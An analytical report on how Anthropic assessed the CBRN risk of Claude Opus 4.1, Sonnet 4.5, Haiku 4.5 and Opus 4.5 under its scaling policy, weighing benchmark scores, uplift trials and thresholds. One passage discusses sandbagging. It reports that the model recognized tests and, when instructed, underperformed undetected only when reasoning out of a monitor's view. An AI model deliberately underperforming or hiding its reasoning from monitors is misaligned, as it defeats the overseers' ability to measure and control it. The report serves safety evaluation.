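This has no practical effect for CBRN-3. It matters more whether Anthropic used a helpful-only model for the creative biology and computational biology tests, because the CBRN-4 verdict depends on them. The addendum does not mention helpful-only models, and Anthropic's later explanation covers only virology task 2. Anthropic found that a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4.5 outscored the release version on the computational tasks, so safety training can affect those scores too. Readers cannot tell whether it lowered Opus 4.1's scores.

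### Was Opus 4 below CBRN-4?

If Opus 4.1 is no more capable than Opus 4, it is below CBRN-4 only if Opus 4 was. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was below the threshold included a creative biology score close to Sonnet 3.7's and results below the lower bound on four of the six computational tasks. One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity also questioned helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4 over two days. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but judged Opus 4 about as capable as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered far from the threshold.

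Anthropic judged Opus 4.1 by its similarity to Opus 4, and Opus 4 largely by its similarity to Sonnet 3.7. Both judgments therefore rely on the original judgment about Sonnet 3.7, and small gains can add up from one model to the next without being noticed. Anthropic also described its work on how a model might help a state program as "still preliminary", so it was judging how close a model was to a threshold that it had not finished working out.

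The computational tasks are the exception, because their bounds do not depend on how a model's predecessor did. Opus 4.1 failed four of them, which is direct evidence that it lacked some of the skills Anthropic associates with CBRN-4. Together with the expert's findings on Opus 4, this makes the verdict on Opus 4.1 plausible. But the evidence is weaker than the phrase "substantially below concerning thresholds" suggests, because the only human judgment in it is about Opus 4.

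### Light testing and small steps

Anthropic has good practical reasons not to test every update in full. In May, participants in its uplift trial each had up to two days to write a plan, and Deloitte specialists then graded the results. Deloitte staff also spent three days on red teaming. Repeating all this for each minor release would leave Anthropic less time to improve the tests. A company that had to run a full assessment for every update might also release fewer safety fixes.

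thezvi agreed that some cutoff is necessary and was glad that Anthropic had run tests it did not have to run. He thought it very unlikely that a minor update would cross another threshold so soon after the move to ASL-3. But he also found that the criteria for skipping a full assessment looked "a little loose" once Anthropic had applied them in practice.

One reason for concern is that the size of an update depends on the measure. Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, reported that Opus 4.1 improved on Opus 4 by about as much as Sonnet 4 had improved on Sonnet 3.7 in a test of junior developers' work. Anthropic had given Sonnet 4 a full assessment. Coding ability differs from skill in biology, and thezvi concluded that the update had little effect on anything far removed from coding. But the computational biology tasks are closer to coding, because they require a model to run software and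 fix its own errors.

The policy limits how far small updates can add up without a full assessment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic compares a new model with the last one that went through comprehensive testing, even if it has released others since. If each update raises effective compute by a factor of 1.5, the total increase after three updates is 1.5³, or about 3.4, and Anthropic can still skip the full assessment. After four updates it is about 5.1, and Anthropic must carry one out. The six-month condition would trigger an assessment even if compute did not increase.

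Within those limits, the approach is safe only if the last full assessment found the model far enough below the next threshold to improve without crossing it. A model just below CBRN-4 could cross it well before its effective compute quadrupled. The informal forecasts the policy requires are meant to guard against this, but Anthropic has acknowledged that they are rough. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy then required. Its methods could not give "confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved smoothly.

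Later results show that the steps added up. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November, it reported a score of 47.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, up from 42.9% for Opus 4.1. The creative biology score had also risen slightly, and the model exceeded the lower bound on one more computational task. On LAB-Bench's protocol questions, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.91, though differences in how Anthropic ran the test may explain part of that. None of these figures shows that a model had reached CBRN-4, but they do show that scores can change this much within the six months that the policy allows between full assessments.

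Light testing was a reasonable choice for Opus 4.1. The model came soon after a full assessment, its scores barely changed, and it kept the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's failure to use a helpful-only model on virology task 2 is harder to defend, because it had used one for part of the same task three months earlier.

Anthropic has since changed the rule. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, so even a minor update is reviewed within that time. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis only if a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The policy sets no figure for "significantly". A system card can count as a public analysis, so a short document like the Opus 4.1 addendum might raise the level of capability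 that the next model must significantly exceed before it needs its own analysis. This was not possible under version 2.2.

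## Claude Sonnet 4.5: ASL-3 by comparison, ASL-4 ruled out by automated tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the month after Opus 4.1. The previous Sonnet model, Sonnet 4, ran under ASL-2, while the two Opus models already had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had to decide whether Sonnet 4.5 should stay at ASL-2, move to ASL-3, or move to ASL-4 because it had improved so much. It chose ASL-3, which it had not previously applied to a Sonnet model.

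Anthropic relied on automated tests both to apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and to rule out ASL-4. It ran no uplift trial and brought in no outside experts for red teaming, although it had done both for Opus 4. High scores on the automated tests supported the ASL-3 decision but made it harder to rule out ASL-4.

As with Opus 4.1, Anthropic argued that Sonnet 4.5 did not need a full assessment because it was not "notably more capable". Only four months had passed since the May tests, so the six-month condition did not apply. Anthropic gave no estimate of effective compute to show that the model also fell short of the fourfold condition.

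Anthropic's marketing suggested a bigger step. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* called the model the best in the world at coding and reported a score of 61.4% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, up from 42.2% for Sonnet 4. Only tests in risky domains count under the policy, so these claims don't contradict Anthropic's position. But Sonnet 4.5 also scored higher than any previous Claude model on both long-form virology tasks, and outsiders can't convert those gains into effective compute.

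### The case for ASL-3

Anthropic reported these results on the CBRN-3 tests:

| Test | Threshold | Best earlier Claude result | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | 0.50 to rule out, 0.80 to rule in | 0.85 (Opus 4.1) | 0.89 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | 0.50 to rule out, 0.80 to rule in | 0.75 (Opus 4) | 0.88 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 22.1% | 42.9% (Opus 4.1) | 39.7% |
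| DNA screening evasion | One workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four tasks | Three of four | Three of four |

Sonnet 4.5 differed most clearly from Sonnet 4 on the virology tasks, where it scored 0.89 and 0.88, compared with 0.55 and 0.64 for Sonnet 4 when Anthropic tested it in May. On DNA screening, Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the Opus models, but it still could not reliably meet the two criteria they had struggled with.

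However, Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1 on LAB-Bench's cloning questions and scored 3.2 percentage points lower on VCT. The VCT gap could easily be due to chance. If Anthropic asked each of the 322 questions once, the standard error of a score near 40% is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 322), or about 2.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between two models could be larger.

Anthropic concluded from these scores that Sonnet 4.5 needed the same safeguards as Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 largely because of how much the model helped people in an uplift trial and what experts found when they questioned it. The argument for Sonnet 4.5 was indirect, because it assumed that models with similar automated scores give people similar help.

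That assumption is reasonable here because a mistake would have fairly minor consequences. If Sonnet 4.5 did not need ASL-3, the main drawback for users would be that the classifiers sometimes blocked harmless conversations. Anthropic reported that it had halved the rate of such false alarms since May, and it let users switch to Sonnet 4, which it described as posing "a lower CBRN risk", to continue an interrupted conversation.

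### Two scores above the rule-in line

Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model to score above the 80% rule-in line on both long-form virology tasks. Anthropic still wrote that it had not determined whether the model had "definitively passed" the CBRN-3 threshold. It said only that it could not clearly rule out the risk, and it called ASL-3 a precautionary, provisional measure, as it had for Opus 4.

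Failing to rule out CBRN-3 was enough to require ASL-3, so confirming that the model had reached that threshold would not have added any safeguards, though it would have made it harder to return the model to ASL-2 later. Anthropic says in the Sonnet 4.5 card that a high score on a rule-in test is not decisive by itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide after considering "the totality of the evidence".

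Anthropic did not include that explanation in the definition of rule-in tests it published in May. It described the tests then as difficult to carry out because they "typically involve human uplift trials". The change may only spell out existing practice, since the same two people already made the final decision. But it makes explicit that no test score can require Anthropic to find that a model has crossed a threshold.

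There are good reasons not to treat the two scores as decisive. Both tasks give the model several attempts, neither involves a novice trying to follow the model's advice, and Sonnet 4.5 failed the DNA screening test. Anthropic did not give these reasons. It compared the two scores with those of earlier models without mentioning that both were above 80%.

Anthropic chose not to run an uplift trial, which could have provided more direct evidence of whether Sonnet 4.5 had crossed CBRN-3. That question stayed open, but it did not affect the choice of safeguards.

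### The case against ASL-4

The comparison with Opus 4 could not establish that Sonnet 4.5 was below CBRN-4. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.1 was below the threshold because it was about as capable as Opus 4. But Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 was better than both models in several areas, so it needed separate evidence that the improvement was not large enough to reach the threshold.

Anthropic relied mainly on the six computational biology tasks. It stated a rule for interpreting them, under which the test supports ruling out ASL-4 "if the mean performance remains below the lower bound threshold". The results for individual tasks had changed since May:

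| Task | Claude 4 models, May 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly below the lower bound | Clearly below |
| 2 | Half of outputs above the lower bound | No separate description; mean similar or lower |
| 3 | Clearly below | A number of outputs above; mean higher |
| 4 | A substantial number of outputs above | A number of outputs above; mean higher |
| 5 | Clearly below | Clearly below, despite some high-scoring attempts |
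| 6 | Clearly below | Clearly below |

Sonnet 4.5 was therefore clearly below the lower bound on three tasks, compared with four for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, which were also clearly below it on Task 3.

Anthropic reported that the means and medians for Tasks 3 and 4 stayed below the upper bound. This is a weaker claim than its own rule requires, because a mean must fall below the lower bound to help rule out ASL-4.

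The published details allow a rough estimate of Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Task 3. Each attempt scores either 0 or 1, so any output above the lower bound is a complete success. The median was below the upper bound, so at least half of the attempts failed. Anthropic also noted that the middle half of the scores covered a wide range, which requires about a quarter or more of the attempts to have succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to have solved the task in roughly 25% to 50% of its attempts.

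Even the lower success rate could be useful to someone who can recognize a correct result. At 25%, four independent attempts have about a 68% chance (1 − 0.75⁴) of producing at least one success.

### What the summary left out

In its overview of the biology results, Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.5 "remained below our ASL-4 rule-out thresholds". In its conclusions on the release decision, it made the stronger claim that the model was "well below ASL-4 thresholds". Anthropic did not mention in either statement that the model was clearly below the threshold on only half the tasks, which is reported in the detailed results about ten pages after the overview.

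Anthropic later described the earlier results differently. In November, it reported that Opus 4.5 had crossed the lower bound on three of the six tasks, and that previous models had already crossed the same three. Those previous models very likely included Sonnet 4.5, because Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had each been below the lower bound on four tasks.

Three readings would reconcile the summary with the results. Anthropic may have meant that the six tasks, taken together, still indicated a model below CBRN-4. It may have meant the upper bounds, or the CBRN-4 threshold itself instead of the thresholds for individual tests. The first reading is the most natural, but it makes the verdict a judgment about mixed evidence, while the summary reads as though the model had failed every test.

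Anthropic handled a similar problem more openly elsewhere in the same card. It has an ASL-4 threshold for AI research, and Sonnet 4.5 exceeded the limits on some of those tests. Anthropic declared a few of them "no longer valid as rule-out evaluations" and turned to other evidence. On a second set of research tasks, the model scored 0.514, below the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had fixed in advance. None of the seven researchers Anthropic surveyed thought the model could fully replace a junior colleague. For biology, the only other CBRN-4 test was the set of creative biology questions, which Anthropic considered weak evidence.

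### The data leakage defense

Anthropic attributed some of the high scores to data leakage, meaning the model had found or recalled a published answer. It thought this had probably happened on Task 5, where some attempts scored above the threshold.

The Task 5 results fit that explanation. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had also produced some high scores there, and Sonnet 4.5's average was lower than theirs. Unlike an occasional lucky search, a real gain in skill would normally raise the average.

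The defense is weaker for Tasks 3 and 4. Anthropic described "moderate improvements" in the average scores on both and did not attribute them to leakage. Leaked answers might still have contributed, since Anthropic warned that leaks affected "some of these tasks" without saying which. But earlier models presumably had access to the same leaks, so leakage alone does not readily explain why Sonnet 4.5 did better.

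Transcripts of the attempts could help settle this by showing whether the model worked out an answer or looked it up. Anthropic reported in May that its staff and experts from Faculty, the company that helped develop the tasks, had manually analyzed many transcripts. It reported the same for Opus 4.5 in November. The Sonnet 4.5 card does not mention such a review, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic checked its explanation this way.

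### One answer or the best of thirty

Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48 on the creative biology questions, the same as Opus 4.1. Counting only the best of 30 answers to each question raised the score to 0.79. As with Opus 4, Anthropic preferred the average because an adversary would not know which answer was right.

This argument is stronger for a novice than for a state program, the user that matters for CBRN-4. A state program might have laboratories in which to test the most promising answers. But even biologists with PhDs do badly on these questions and probably could not pick out the best answer by reading all 30, and testing every answer could take a lot of time and money.

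The realistic figure for such a program may therefore lie somewhere between the two scores. Suppose a team identifies the best answer half the time and otherwise chooses at random. Its expected score would be:

0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.635

Anthropic used the test to check whether the new model was better than earlier ones, and the choice of measure matters less for that purpose. Sonnet 4.5 showed no improvement over the Opus models on either measure. On the best-of-30 measure, it scored about the same as Opus 4.1 and slightly below Opus 4.

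However, Anthropic had changed the comparison since May, when it treated a score on par with Sonnet 3.7's average of 0.41 as weak evidence for a rule-out. In September, it compared the score with "previous Claude models", which by then included Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5 would probably have passed under the old wording too, because its difference of 0.07 from Sonnet 3.7 is within the combined margin of error. But if the reference point rises with each release, the test becomes less likely to detect the gradual improvement that Anthropic had warned about.

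### "Trending towards" acceleration

Anthropic did warn in its detailed results that Sonnet 4.5 was "trending towards the ability to help accelerate computational biology and bioinformatics tasks" related to designing pathogens and predicting the effects of variants. In May, it had described Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as "still substantially far away" from helping to accelerate the same kind of work.

This is a notable change in four months, and it is directly relevant to CBRN-4, because Anthropic lists "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one way a model could give a state program substantial help. Yet Anthropic repeated word for word its May statement that its models were "significantly far away" from the threshold.

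Both statements can be true, because computational work is only one part of a weapons program, and a model that speeds up some of it may not help much with the rest. But the automated tests could not show how far the model was from the threshold. That would have required evidence of how much the model helped skilled people, which Anthropic had not collected for Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4, Anthropic at least had an expert's assessment.

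Later evidence makes Anthropic's decision to rule out ASL-4 for Sonnet 4.5 more convincing. In November, Anthropic ran an uplift trial of Opus 4.5 with PhD-level participants, and the result came close to its warning lines without crossing them. Opus 4.5 had crossed the same three lower bounds as Sonnet 4.5 and scored slightly higher on creative biology. If Opus 4.5 was below CBRN-4, Sonnet 4.5 probably was too, but Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released Sonnet 4.5.

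### A published response

In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the commentator thezvi agreed with both decisions, writing that the model "very clearly wasn't a big enough jump to get to ASL-4". Since Anthropic had mostly reused its earlier tests, he suggested that any real dispute would be with the policy, not with how Anthropic had tested this model.

He was less comfortable with the tone. Across the ASL-4 tests, including those on AI research, he saw several thresholds where Sonnet 4.5 was "starting to creep into range". He did not think Anthropic took seriously enough the possibility that a model could reach them within months.

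thezvi also asked whether the model might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than it could. Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when Anthropic was testing its behavior, and he wondered how anyone would know if it was holding back. He raised this about the cybersecurity tests, but it applies to any decision that rests on low scores. When Anthropic told the model to underperform without alerting a monitor, he noted, it did so to a substantial degree only if it could reason where the monitor couldn't see. That result concerns what the model can do on instruction, and neither he nor Anthropic reported evidence that it had held back on the biology tests.

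## Claude Haiku 4.5: why a later model was released under ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of its small, fast models, in October 2025, two weeks after Sonnet 4.5. It released the model under ASL-2, though it had put its two previous releases under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* justified this by saying that the model posed "only limited risks" of helping to produce CBRN weapons.

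To release Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, Anthropic had to rule out the CBRN-3 threshold. That is harder than saying it couldn't rule the threshold out, which was all it had to say about CBRN-3 for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was the only one of the four models that would have received stricter safeguards if it had done better on the CBRN-3 tests.

### The argument from Sonnet 4

Because Haiku 4.5 was a smaller model, Anthropic set out to confirm that it did not need ASL-3, and used only automated tests to do so. The argument had three steps:

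1. Sonnet 4 was below CBRN-3. Anthropic had concluded this in May 2025, partly from tests with human participants.
2. Haiku 4.5 was no better than Sonnet 4 at the relevant biology, judging by automated scores.
3. Haiku 4.5 was therefore also below CBRN-3, and ASL-2 was enough.

Anthropic published these scores in support of the second step:

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench: protocols | 0.74 | 0.69 |
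| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| LAB-Bench: figures | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Long-form virology task 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| DNA screening: three of the five criteria | 1 | 1 |
| DNA screening: criterion 3 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| DNA screening: criterion 4 | Below 0.50 | 0.50 |

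Anthropic took the Haiku 4.5 scores from its best-performing snapshot, and found no statistically significant difference when it tested the version it released.

Anthropic described Haiku 4.5 as "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five tests (LAB-Bench, VCT and virology task 2) and discussed the other two separately.

### The two exceptions

On virology task 1, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 higher than Sonnet 4. Anthropic traced the gain mainly to sequence design, where Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.70. It argued that the gain was not worrying because Haiku 4.5's total was still "well below" those of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and because its score of only 0.19 for sequence design on task 2 suggested that it was "not robustly capable" of this kind of work.

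The first reason is weak. Opus 4.1 scored 0.85 on task 1, so Haiku 4.5 was closer to that ASL-3 model than to Sonnet 4. It had covered nearly two thirds of the distance between them:

(0.76 − 0.60) / (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.64

The second reason is better. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 did reasonably well on both sequence design tasks, while Haiku 4.5 did well on task 1 and very badly on task 2, so its skill does seem narrower. But the tasks concern different pathogens, and an attacker would need to succeed with only one, so the good result on task 1 still matters.

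A lot therefore depends on the 0.19 score, and refusals had already caused problems on this task with Sonnet 4 and, it seems, Opus 4.1. Anthropic tested helpful-only versions of Haiku 4.5 but did not specify whether the reported snapshot was one of them. A different snapshot might also have done better on task 2. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.87 on the protocol half of the task, so it was not refusing everything. Anthropic could have settled the matter by stating whether any refusals occurred.

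The other exception was the DNA screening test, where Haiku 4.5 scored 0.50 on criterion 4 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42. This was the only criterion still far from saturated. Anthropic described Haiku 4.5's score as slightly higher than those of previous models but still not a reliable pass.

That keeps Haiku 4.5 below the test's fixed threshold, but it does not support the claim that the model was no better than Sonnet 4. Haiku 4.5, a small ASL-2 model, scored slightly higher than the larger ASL-3 models on the criterion that mattered most, although a gap of 0.08 on a test with ten pathogens may be noise.

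### How clear the other three results were

Only virology task 2 shows a large gap in Sonnet 4's favor. On VCT the difference is four percentage points. If Anthropic asked each of the 322 questions once and the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.32 × 0.68 / 322 + 0.36 × 0.64 / 322) ≈ 0.037

The gap is barely larger than one standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

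On LAB-Bench, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.02 to 0.05 lower than Sonnet 4 on three tasks and 0.09 higher on the fourth, figures, which had kept larger Claude models from reaching the LAB-Bench threshold. The two models' averages over all four tasks were almost equal, at 0.573 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.578 for Sonnet 4.

Between May and October, the score Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4 rose from 0.55 to 0.60 on virology task 1 and fell from 0.635 to 0.58 on task 2. Anthropic did not explain why. Changes of about 0.05 are too small to account for Haiku 4.5's results on either task, but they are as large as most of the differences on VCT and LAB-Bench.

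Haiku 4.5 was about equal to Sonnet 4 on general biology, better on one of the two long virology tasks and much worse on the other. These results fit Anthropic's phrase "performance comparable to Claude Sonnet 4" better than its phrase "clearly below".

### "Well below" the thresholds

In explaining its decision, Anthropic made the stronger claim that Haiku 4.5 "remained well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern". The biology scores only partly support this claim about fixed thresholds.

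Haiku 4.5 scored 0.17 on task 2, far below the 0.50 rule-out line. It also fell short on DNA screening and LAB-Bench. But its VCT score of 0.32 was above the threshold of 0.221, the average score of human experts. On task 1 it scored 0.76, well above the rule-out line and only 0.04 below the rule-in line.

The VCT result is the less worrying of the two because the test no longer distinguished ASL-2 models from ASL-3 models. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed a score of 0.397 for Sonnet 3.7, an ASL-2 model. Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model, had the same score.

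The result on task 1 is harder to dismiss. A score between the two thresholds requires more evaluation, so for Haiku 4.5 Anthropic looked at the other automated tests. The description "well below" fits better in the one other domain with an ASL-3 test, where Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of hard software engineering problems, against a threshold of 50%.

Anthropic could not clear Sonnet 4 on the fixed thresholds either, because both of its virology scores also fell between the thresholds. It cleared Sonnet 4 using evidence from people, and the case for Haiku 4.5 relies on that same evidence.

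### What had cleared Sonnet 4

The main evidence was the May uplift trial. Anthropic reported an average score of 42% ± 11% for the group with Sonnet 4 and 25% ± 13% for the control group, an uplift ratio of 1.70. That was below the limit of 2.8 and not much above the 1.53 it reported for Sonnet 3.7. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures.

With such small groups, the ratio is imprecise. Anthropic did not define its margins of error, but if they are independent, a standard approximation gives the margin on the ratio:

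1.70 × √((13/25)² + (11/42)²) ≈ 0.99

That puts the ratio between about 0.7 and 2.7. The approximation is rough when the margins are this wide, but it shows that the top of the range is just under the limit.

Anthropic also disclosed that the participants had used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the final model. The company planned further testing and did not expect the results to change its decision.

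Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also questioned Sonnet 4. They saw some improvement in some of the steps for acquiring and developing a weapon, but not enough to increase the harm. They judged the model similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and found that Sonnet 4 still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

A third test was less useful. Deloitte had written 33 questions about biological weapons, and a model reached the threshold if it matched or beat experts on more than 80% of them. Sonnet 4 beat the experts on 17 questions, the same number as Opus 4, the model whose risk Anthropic could not rule out. Anthropic also considered the scoring unreliable because people graded the answers by hand.

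Two different kinds of human test gave consistent results, which is decent evidence that Sonnet 4 was below CBRN-3. The evidence is weaker for Haiku 4.5, because the trial measured an early version of Sonnet 4 and the link from there to Haiku 4.5 depends on automated scores, which are mixed. Haiku 4.5 could have produced more uplift than Sonnet 4 did if task 1 measures something that helps a novice, but it would have produced less if task 2 is the better guide.

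### What Anthropic left out

An uplift trial of Haiku 4.5 could have answered that question. Anthropic left out human testing because it takes a lot of resources, while automated tests are quick and easy to repeat. In the February 2026 Risk Report, however, Anthropic said it reserves uplift trials for models that are "below the frontier and thus require more thorough assessment" to decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. Haiku 4.5 fits that description better than the other three models do. Perhaps Anthropic thought the model's level was not in doubt, but that is hard to defend given its score of 0.76 on task 1.

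Government partners did not test the model before its release either. Anthropic said this was because Haiku 4.5 was not a frontier model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic advertised "near-frontier performance", mostly for coding. The two descriptions are compatible, but a model behind the frontier can still be above the CBRN-3 threshold, since Anthropic had been unable to rule that threshold out for Opus 4 five months earlier.

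Anthropic ran its CBRN-4 tests on Haiku 4.5 as a precaution, although the policy did not require them for an ASL-2 model. It wrote that Haiku 4.5 scored "clearly below Claude Sonnet 4 on all tests" but published no figures.

Sonnet 4 had averaged 0.37 ± 0.08 on the creative biology questions. If Haiku 4.5 had a similar margin of error and "clearly" means a gap larger than the two margins combined, Haiku 4.5 scored under about 0.26. But Anthropic also used "clearly" for a four-point gap on VCT, so readers can't assume it means this. The verdict is still easy to believe, because Sonnet 4 was far from CBRN-4 and Haiku 4.5 would have needed a large and very uneven improvement to get there.

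### Haiku 4.5 in use

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, without the real-time classifiers that stop ASL-3 models from giving dangerous biology answers. It made the model available to all users on the first day and offered it to developers as a direct replacement for Sonnet 4 in coding, at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed.

That leaves the model's own refusals as the main barrier between a user and a harmful answer. Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 gave a harmless response 99.38% of the time to simple requests that clearly broke the usage policy. Its predecessor, Haiku 3.5, did so 99.72% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant.

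Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 3.5 differed mostly on scientific topics, including biological and radiological weapons. Haiku 4.5 occasionally answered such requests in general terms, apparently because it treated them as having an academic purpose. Anthropic gave the example of a question about how to make a dangerous pathogen. Haiku 3.5 refused outright, while Haiku 4.5 began with extensive caveats and legal restrictions and then gave a high-level, theoretical answer. Anthropic judged the answer not nearly detailed enough to be used for harm, but said it was working to make future models refuse more consistently.

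Haiku 3.5 was stricter partly because it refused requests indiscriminately, including 4.26% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 0.02% for Haiku 4.5. It also did worse in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, failing up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any. In conversations about biological weapons, Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5 was better at detecting when a user began to depart from the legitimate purpose they had claimed.

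Haiku 4.5 was therefore an improvement for most users, but refusals are much less effective against someone determined to get around them. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that publicly known universal jailbreaks could still get past the refusals of most AI models that lack classifiers.

Anthropic's case for ASL-2 does not depend on stopping such people, because it argued that its ASL-2 models could not help an attacker much, "even if fully accessible to them", and so add little catastrophic risk. This position is coherent, but it relies entirely on the capability tests. Applying ASL-3 to Sonnet 4.5 as a precaution risked some unnecessary blocking, but if Anthropic was wrong about Haiku 4.5, it released a model that could help a novice make a weapon and had no strong safeguards against that use.

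### Whether Anthropic revisited the decision

Anthropic has kept Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2. The February 2026 Risk Report lists it as a "major commercial model" with ASL-2 safeguards. The report rates the overall risk that Anthropic's models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

In that report, Anthropic based its account of ASL-2 models on Sonnet 4, which it called the most capable of them, although it already classed Sonnet 4 as a legacy model. Haiku 4.5 appears only once in the table of biology results, for virology task 1, where Anthropic used its score of 0.76 because it was higher than Sonnet 4's. The table leaves out the 0.5 rule-out line and gives 0.8 as the ASL-3 threshold for the virology tasks, so by that measure Haiku 4.5 was slightly below the threshold.

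Anthropic also said that since May 2025 it had required ASL-3 for any model with general capabilities similar to or greater than those of Opus 4, which it judged by comparing automated scores. Haiku 4.5 was weaker than Opus 4 on most tests, so it fell under ASL-2. But Anthropic remained highly uncertain whether its ASL-3 models had crossed the threshold at all. Opus 4 therefore marks the point at which the company stopped being confident that its models were below the threshold, and the real danger could begin at a somewhat higher or lower level of capability.

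A lapse that Anthropic disclosed later in 2026 meant that some people used ASL-3 models without a protection that Haiku 4.5 lacked for everyone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The lapse doesn't bear on how capable Haiku 4.5 is, but The Next Web considered it the most serious matter in Anthropic's report, which gives some idea of how important it is to assign a model the right safety level.

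In October 2026, a year after the release, Anthropic (2026) still listed Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 on its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its models. It repeated the original reasoning and mentioned both exceptions, but described the model as only "slightly above" Sonnet 4 on the first, virology task 1. The gap on that task was 0.16, larger than the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic made the opposite choice for the model's successor, Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. It treated the new model as meeting CB-1, the threshold that had replaced CBRN-3, and so gave it automated filters that block attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic again ran only automated tests, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier. On four of them, Haiku 5.5 scored about as high as Sonnet 5 or higher, but below Opus 5, and all three models received the same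 safeguards. Light testing carries less risk here because Anthropic was not relying on the scores to justify leaving the filters off.

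## Claude Opus 4.5: a verdict "less clear" than Anthropic wanted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, according to Epoch AI's database entry *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic put the model under ASL-3 and concluded that it did not cross CBRN-4. Applying ASL-3 was easy to justify because Opus 4.5 was a stronger successor to models that already had those safeguards, but ruling out CBRN-4 was harder. In September, Anthropic had written in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that it "could confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities across all domains". Two months later, it wrote that doing so with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult".

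### What a full assessment had to establish

Opus 4.5 was the only one of the four models to get a comprehensive assessment. The policy's six-month condition called for one, because Opus 4.5 was released six months after Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the last models to get one. Anthropic instead cited Opus 4.5's strong performance on many tests.

Opus 4.5 was going to have ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so the assessment mattered mainly for CBRN-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a model to be "sufficiently far away" from that threshold, which is stricter than requiring that it hasn't crossed it. Anthropic has to judge that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold through later changes, such as a customer fine-tuning it or a thief improving a stolen copy, unless widely available techniques improve surprisingly fast.

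Anthropic must also argue that it has tested for every threat that carries substantial risk. It must explain why the tests gave the results they did, and check that they reflect the model's abilities and not a flaw in the test. If Anthropic could not make this case, it would need the ASL-4 safeguards that it had not yet written.

### The argument

Anthropic did not lay out its case step by step, but it amounts to this:

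1. A model that could substantially help a state weapons program would be good at creative biology, at computational work on pathogens and at guiding experts through a complete protocol. This premise comes from Anthropic's own analysis of the threat, which it calls preliminary.
2. Opus 4.5 was about as good as earlier Claude models at the first two of these skills, or slightly better. The evidence is its scores on the creative biology questions and the six computational biology tasks.
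3. Experts who used Opus 4.5 still wrote protocols containing critical failures, and it improved their scores by less than the amount Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The evidence is an uplift trial with PhD-level participants.
4. Outside specialists who questioned the model found some increase in risk, but not enough to call for more protection. The evidence is their red teaming.
5. Opus 4.5 therefore did not cross CBRN-4, and ASL-3 was enough.

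The conclusion depends heavily on the link between these tests and a real weapons program, the part Anthropic said it understood least. If a state program would benefit most from a skill that none of the tests measures, the verdict could be wrong even if every score is accurate.

### The automated scores

Anthropic reported these results on the tests it had also given to Sonnet 4.5:

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
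|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology task 1 | 0.89 | 0.845 |
| Long-form virology task 2 | 0.88 | 0.912 |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 0.397 | 0.477 |
| DNA screening evasion | Not reached | Not reached |
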